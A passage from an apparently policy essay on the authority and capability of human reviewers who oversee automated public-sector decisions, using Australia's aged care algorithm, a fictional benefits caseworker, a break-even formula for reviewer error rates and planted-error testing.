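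Suppliers are a harder case. Suppose the company behind Marta's system updates it overnight, and the next morning the system begins refusing people with irregular incomes. Nobody at the municipality could have prevented the update. A careless reading of the first half of the principle would excuse them all, and any agency could escape accountability by buying its systems instead of building them.

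But an official signed a contract that let the supplier make changes without notice, and that official can answer for it. The supplier answers to the municipality under the contract and, in the EU, to regulators as the system's provider. The refused applicant has no contract with the supplier, so the municipality still has to answer to her. If every supplier refused to give notice of changes, a small municipality may have had no choice of terms. It could still have chosen not to buy, though that is a poor option when the old software no longer works.

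### Does every reviewer need an override?

Australia's health department wanted fixed results so that people with similar needs would receive similar funding. Greg Pugh, a senior official, supported this at the Senate hearing with figures from the previous system. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. People had also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh linked to some recipients getting more than they needed.

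These figures show large differences but not their cause. Some regions may have older or sicker residents, and some people may have left money unspent because they could not find a provider. Still, some American judges overrode risk scores more often for Black defendants, which is a reason for caution about discretion.

Supporters of an override reply that the tool ignores some of what assessors learn. Egan's (2026) *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* reports that the minister, Sam Rae, defended the tool by saying that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice". But the department told senators that the algorithm does not use assessors' free-text notes, which help with the support plan but do not affect the funding level. Aged Care Insite's *First Robodebt, now aged care?* objects that without discretion, workers "can't respond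 to what they find, only to what the tool allows".

Whether a reviewer needs the power to override an AI system should depend on whether she can learn something relevant that is unavailable to the system. If a yearly renewal depends on one confirmed fact, she only needs the power to correct that fact. If the decision depends on how dementia affects a particular household, someone must be able to override the result. That person need not be the first reviewer, but a claimant should be able to reach them before the decision does harm. An agency can protect equal treatment by comparing how different reviewers treat similar cases.

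The Senate's bill would allow overrides only upwards. That makes sense if the worst harm is going without care, but it doesn't help people lower on the waiting list when someone else receives too much. The Weekly Source (2026) reported that an earlier proposal went further. It aimed to limit the tool to "a supporting capacity" and let assessors record an outcome based on their professional judgement.

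### Front-line staff or senior officials?

Front-line staff have usually met the person and can act quickly. Before the department let assessors edit completed assessments, an older person had to request a formal review to fix a simple mistake, and the review could take up to 90 days (HelloCare, 2026). Requiring a senior official's approval for every correction would bring back some of that delay.

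Senior officials see more cases, control budgets and are easier for a parliament to question. Australia's new editing process gives some authority to middle managers. If a second assessment produces a different funding level, the assessor's manager must choose one of the two results, both produced by the algorithm. The manager works for the assessment organisation, which has a contract to protect.

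The five powers should be divided among different levels. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the radiologist overrides a wrong output for one patient. The clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected types of case, then informs the technical team and the supplier. A committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.

A benefits agency could divide the powers similarly. Caseworkers could depart from the system's outputs, and the system owner could pause the system at once, without a committee's permission. A more senior official would decide whether to restart it. Pausing should be easier than restarting, because a wrong pause lasts only until someone reviews it, provided that staff can keep paying people in the meantime. Changing the system may need money or new legislation, which only senior officials and ministers can provide. For example, no assessor could have ordered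 the review and refinement of Australia's aged care algorithm, for which the government has set aside A$18.1 million, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

### A working definition

An overseer has appropriate authority if they can influence everything the agency expects them to answer for, in time to prevent or repair harm, and without facing consequences that would deter a conscientious person. An agency has arranged authority appropriately if each of the five powers belongs to an identifiable person who answers to a forum for using it or failing to use it.

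An auditor could check this by asking the agency to answer the following questions with names, dates and documents:

- Who has the legal power to decide these cases, and which provision grants it?
- When a reviewer thinks a result is wrong, who can change it before it takes effect, and how long does that take?
- Who could pause the system tonight without asking anyone, and when did the agency last rehearse a pause?
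- Which contract terms oblige the supplier to provide logs and test results and to give notice of changes?
- What happened to the last fault that a caseworker reported, and who had the power to correct it?
- How much longer does it take to override a result than to accept it, and do staff targets allow for the difference?
- Has anyone faced questions or discipline for overriding the system, or for failing to?
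- Has anyone lost a power since the agency began planning the system, and who has publicly justified removing it?

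## What "appropriate capability" can mean, and how to measure it

Marta could have all the authority an auditor might check for and still approve a wrong refusal because she lacks the capability to notice the mistake. An agency can test capability more easily than authority because it can count the errors a reviewer catches and the errors she adds.

### Six parts of capability

A reviewer needs to know the field and its law, because otherwise she cannot tell what the right answer would have been. Australia's health department never verified that all its aged care assessors had the required clinical qualifications, so some may have lacked even this knowledge.

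Expertise alone is not enough for effective oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

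An overseer also needs to know where the system tends to fail. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a score that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret it and were unsure how to use it in their decisions.

The biggest reason for the difference between Allegheny County and Poland was probably that Allegheny's staff had information the system had not been given. Call screeners in Allegheny could compare a score with the call and the county's records, while Polish counsellors mostly had the answers they had just typed in.

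The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Similarly, Marta can check a date of birth in seconds but may need half an hour to work out whether two people live as a couple.

Tools can direct an overseer's attention to the files that need it. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system that transcribes and grades recorded interviews. A warning tool alerts the hiring manager when poor sound or a high rate of transcription errors makes a grade doubtful. Without it, the manager would have to replay every recording to find the doubtful grades.

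Finally, a reviewer has to be willing to disagree. This willingness is not purely a personal ability, but Gaube and colleagues count it as part of the capability to intervene. Any practical test will also measure it, because a reviewer who spots an error and lets it pass gets the same score as one who missed it.

The knowledge needed for oversight can be divided among several people. In the hiring example, the manager can judge applicants, a technician can read the system's error statistics, and a compliance officer can recognise discrimination. But then each must know when to consult the others.

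### Which parts governments ask for

The table compares what seven official texts require or recommend for overseers.

| Text | Field and law | System's limits | Information beyond the system | Time | Tools | Willingness to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's Framework | No | For the agency as a whole | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | "Competence", undefined | Yes | No | Only if "support" includes it | Yes, from the provider | Awareness of automation bias |
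| UK draft guidance on automated decisions | No | Yes | Only the data behind the decision | No | No | No |
| Canada's directive (2023 text) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Enough to interpret the output | No | No | A fail-safe, where practicable | No |
| Australian guidance on accountability | Matters the law requires the official to consider | Yes | No | No | No | No |
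| EDPS checklist for EU institutions | Yes | Yes | Only the grounds for the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most governments ask overseers to understand the system, but few ask them to have any information the system lacks. The EU's data protection authorities came closest to asking for this in their 2018 guidelines, where they expected a reviewer to consider all the relevant data.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives the most complete account of appropriate capability. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, a record of the skills each role needs, and a way for operators to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The law firm DLA Piper reads it as requiring a reviewer with "authority, competence, independence, time and information". But it is a self-assessment tool with no legal force, and it leaves the figures to each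 institution, so one could set a limit of 500 files a shift and still meet the workload item.

New Zealand's Framework drew early criticism for omitting AI literacy. *Govt's plan on a page for public sector AI*, from the country's association of IT professionals (ITP), quotes a commentator named Tweedie who called this "an important oversight". The Government's survey of departments had identified literacy and skills as the biggest barrier to adopting AI. The Government does list capability among the six parts of the work programme that supports the Framework, and suggests that agencies use the Framework to design training, but it sets no level of capability for anyone to reach.

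### Why attendance proves little

When governments check capability, they usually check training, and mostly whether staff attended. Even for systems with a very high impact, the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required only documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion, with no test of skill. A department could verify completion with a list of names and dates.

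Some private schemes are no more demanding. *AI Literacy Learning Objectives* (2025), from ForHumanity, an organisation that writes audit criteria for AI, recommends at least 15 minutes of general safety training for one group of employees, who should then be able to define key terms and describe common benefits and risks. That may be reasonable for staff who don't operate the system, but someone who can define an algorithm may still miss a bonus that the system has counted as monthly pay.

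Better training would let staff practise on the system's mistakes. The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of wrong outputs and teaching them how to respond. It cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. Spatola wants governments to pay for training that addresses how officials make decisions, rather than familiarity with the tool. Training goes out of date when a supplier changes the system, so the EDPS advises institutions to re-evaluate their oversight after every update.

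Capability can also decline while a person does the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers lose first-hand command of the work as an AI system takes over more of it, so a better system may get weaker oversight. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma and say that agencies will have to invest deliberately in keeping their staff's expertise. To check whether Marta's skills are fading, her municipality could give her some claims each year without the system's recommendation and compare her answers with the previous year's. The EDPS recommends periodic tests of this kind.

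### When review reduces errors

Suppose the municipality's system makes 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse benefits, and 50 of them are wrong. Marta reviews them all. She corrects 60% of the wrong ones, which is 30. She also wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct ones, which is 38. With the 20 errors she missed, that makes 58 wrong decisions, 8 more than if the municipality had followed the system without her review.

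Her override rate would not show this. She changed 68 recommendations, or 6.8%, which looks like the record of an attentive reviewer. Her colleague Jonas also changed 68, but he caught 45 of the errors and wrongly changed only 23 correct recommendations.

| | No review | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed | 0 | 38 | 23 |
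| Override rate | 0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Errors left | 50 | 58 | 28 |

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the other 5% were mostly corrections or mostly new mistakes.

The general rule is that review reduces the number of errors only if

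h·e > f·(1 − e)

where e is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly changes. The left side is the rate at which she removes errors and the right side is the rate at which she adds them. For Marta, h·e is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%, and f·(1 − e) is 0.04 × 0.95, or 3.8%. To break even, she would have to lower f to 0.03 ÷ 0.95, which is about 3.2%.

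A more accurate system makes the condition harder to meet. If only 1% of the recommendations were wrong, the break-even f would be about 0.6%, and a reviewer with Marta's rates would increase the number of errors from 10 to about 44. If 20% were wrong, the break-even f would be 15%, so she could be quite careless and still reduce errors. That is a poor reason to buy a less accurate system, and the EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

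The rule depends on some assumptions:

- Each case has two possible outcomes, so changing a wrong recommendation always makes it right. If Marta had to set an amount, she could replace one wrong figure with another.
- Somebody can establish the right answer afterwards.
- Both kinds of error do equal harm.

For benefits, the least realistic assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. Suppose all 50 of the system's errors were wrongful refusals, all 38 of Marta's were payments to people who didn't qualify, and the municipality considered a wrongful refusal twice as harmful. The 30 refusals she corrected would then count as 60 against her 38 errors, and her review would be worthwhile. The choice of weights is political, so an elected or senior official should set and publish them before anyone measures the reviewers.

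Reviewing 1,000 cases at six minutes each takes 100 hours, or about 14 seven-hour days. In that time, Marta adds eight errors, while Jonas removes 22, or one about every four and a half hours. His review is worth the time if each error would have cost a family its rent money. If only 300 of the recommendations were refusals, the municipality could instead use the 100 hours to review those for 20 minutes each, but it would then miss every payment the system wrongly granted.

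### Testing with planted errors

To work out h, an agency has to know how many errors its reviewers missed, and missed errors are hard to find. Marta accepted 932 recommendations, of which 20 were wrong. A colleague who carefully rechecked a random 100 of the 932 would find about two errors on average.

The agency can instead plant errors it already knows about. The EDPS describes a similar method for X-ray luggage screening, in which Threat Image Projection software inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells the operator at once whether she spotted them. For benefits, a test team could invent claimants, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, mix the files into Marta's normal work and count how many of the errors she corrects.

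If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50), or about 46% to 74%. Roughly, any true rate in that range could plausibly have produced her result. Her break-even f would be about 2.4% at a catch rate of 46% and about 3.9% at 74%. So if she wrongly changes 3% of correct recommendations, the test cannot show whether her review helps.

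Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 370 planted errors. Eight reviewers could split them, about 46 each, which would measure the team well but could hide one very weak reviewer. The agency should therefore not use the results to decide anyone's pay or dismissal unless it has tested that person many times.

Planted errors do not measure f. To estimate the harm from wrong changes, the agency can have an experienced official recheck the 68 cases Marta changed, without telling the official which outcome was hers. The official would find 30 improvements and 38 mistakes. Since every correction and every new error is among the changed cases, this check alone shows whether her review helps. It costs far less than a planted test and requires no fictional claimants, so an agency should probably begin there. It would still need the planted test to find out how many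 errors get through.

Planted tests take up reviewers' time and can give misleading results. Fifty files at six minutes each take five hours, during which real claimants wait. The planted errors must resemble those the system makes, because a reviewer who spots an impossible birth date may not spot a misread payslip. If planted errors are more common than real ones, reviewers may become more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how well they normally perform. It will understate their performance if they fear punishment for misses and start changing anything doubtful, which raises f.

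The EDPS recommends planting errors only where the test does not harm operators' performance or affect individuals, and recording accuracy and speed each time. A benefits agency should therefore never put a wrong recommendation on a real person's claim, and should make sure no fictional case can trigger a payment or a letter. Reviewers should know that the agency runs tests, but not which files are fictional, and their representatives should help decide what the agency does with the results.

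### A specimen role for a benefits reviewer

An agency could make these requirements concrete by writing them into a job description. Gaube and colleagues provide a template that grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar. The user first describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and their organisation. The user then describes the oversight, which may have separate entries for single cases, patterns across cases and legal compliance. Finally, the user sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

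The following invented example fills in the template for Marta. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part of the template | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide claims for social assistance. The risks are refusing people who qualify and paying people who do not. |
| AI system | Compares declared income with tax records and recommends granting or refusing. It sometimes counts one-off payments as monthly income. |
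| People and organisation | Claimants, caseworkers and the municipal benefits office, which must decide within a legal deadline. |
| Purpose of oversight | Correct wrong recommendations before they take effect. Target: catch 80% of planted errors and wrongly change no more than 1% of correct recommendations. |
| Oversight technology | Shows the payslip beside the income figure the system used, and flags incomes that vary from month to month. It can miss irregular income when tax records are late. |
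| Abilities | Two years of casework in benefits law. Can explain the system's three most common errors and has passed a test on files containing them. |
| Authority | Can change any result without a manager's approval. Can ask the system owner to pause the system. |
| Intentions | Aims for correct decisions. Has no targets for agreeing with the system. |
| Working conditions | At most 40 files a day, with ten minutes on average for each. Can open the full file and telephone the claimant. |
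| Monitor | Reads every recommended refusal and a random tenth of recommended grants. |
| Assess risk | Checks first for one-off payments, irregular income and missing documents. |
| Decide | Records her own view of a refusal before seeing the system's reasons. Writes a short reason for every change and for a sample of acceptances. |
| Intervene | Corrects the result before the letter goes out, and reports repeated errors to the system owner the same day. |

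If she met both targets and the system was wrong in 5% of cases, about 20 errors would remain in every 1,000 cases she read, down from 50. The system owner would need a separate entry that covers monthly error figures for different groups of claimants and the power to pause the system.

Filling in the template exposes gaps. Its instructions ask users to focus on the areas they are responsible for, so a benefits office might complete Marta's entry and assume that the supplier is watching for patterns. The template also records only what an agency intends. A municipality could write "ten minutes" and give her four, so the entry also needs a measured target.

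### A working definition, and who should set the standard

An overseer has appropriate capability if, under their actual working conditions, they notice and correct enough of a system's errors, and add few enough of their own, to reduce the overall harm to people. The agency should be able to show this with recent measurements of overseers' work on the current version of the system. The required reduction depends on how much harm a remaining error could do.

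This definition leaves open whether governments should set fixed standards, such as a minimum number of minutes per case or a minimum share of planted errors caught. A fixed standard is easy to inspect, and an agency cannot lower it to suit its budget. Engineers may soon have something closer to a fixed standard for the EU AI Act. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German technology association VDE expects a forthcoming European standard, EN 18229-1, to offer structured methods for turning the Act's oversight duties into practical measures.

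The argument for judging case by case is that no single number suits every system. The EDPS holds that no one model of oversight fits all cases and that oversight must fit the task and its risks. The break-even rule supports this view. A reviewer who catches 60% of a system's errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct recommendations helps when the system is wrong 5% of the time and does harm when it is wrong 1% of the time. A ten-minute minimum for each review would waste hours on simple renewals and still be too short for a disputed disability claim. Agencies might also train staff to meet the number and ignore whatever it left out.

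Canada's four impact levels are a compromise. All systems at a given level follow the same rules, but each department's own answers determine which level applies.

Governments could instead standardize the method and let the thresholds vary. Every agency would measure e, h, f and the minutes per case in the same way, publish the results, and justify its targets to a body that could reject them. Small municipalities that use the same software could share the planted files. This would work for claims whose correct answer can be confirmed. For a decision such as whether a family needs a visit from a social worker, several experienced officials would first have to judge the same cases separately. If they often disagreed, the agency would have no reliable way to count a reviewer's errors.
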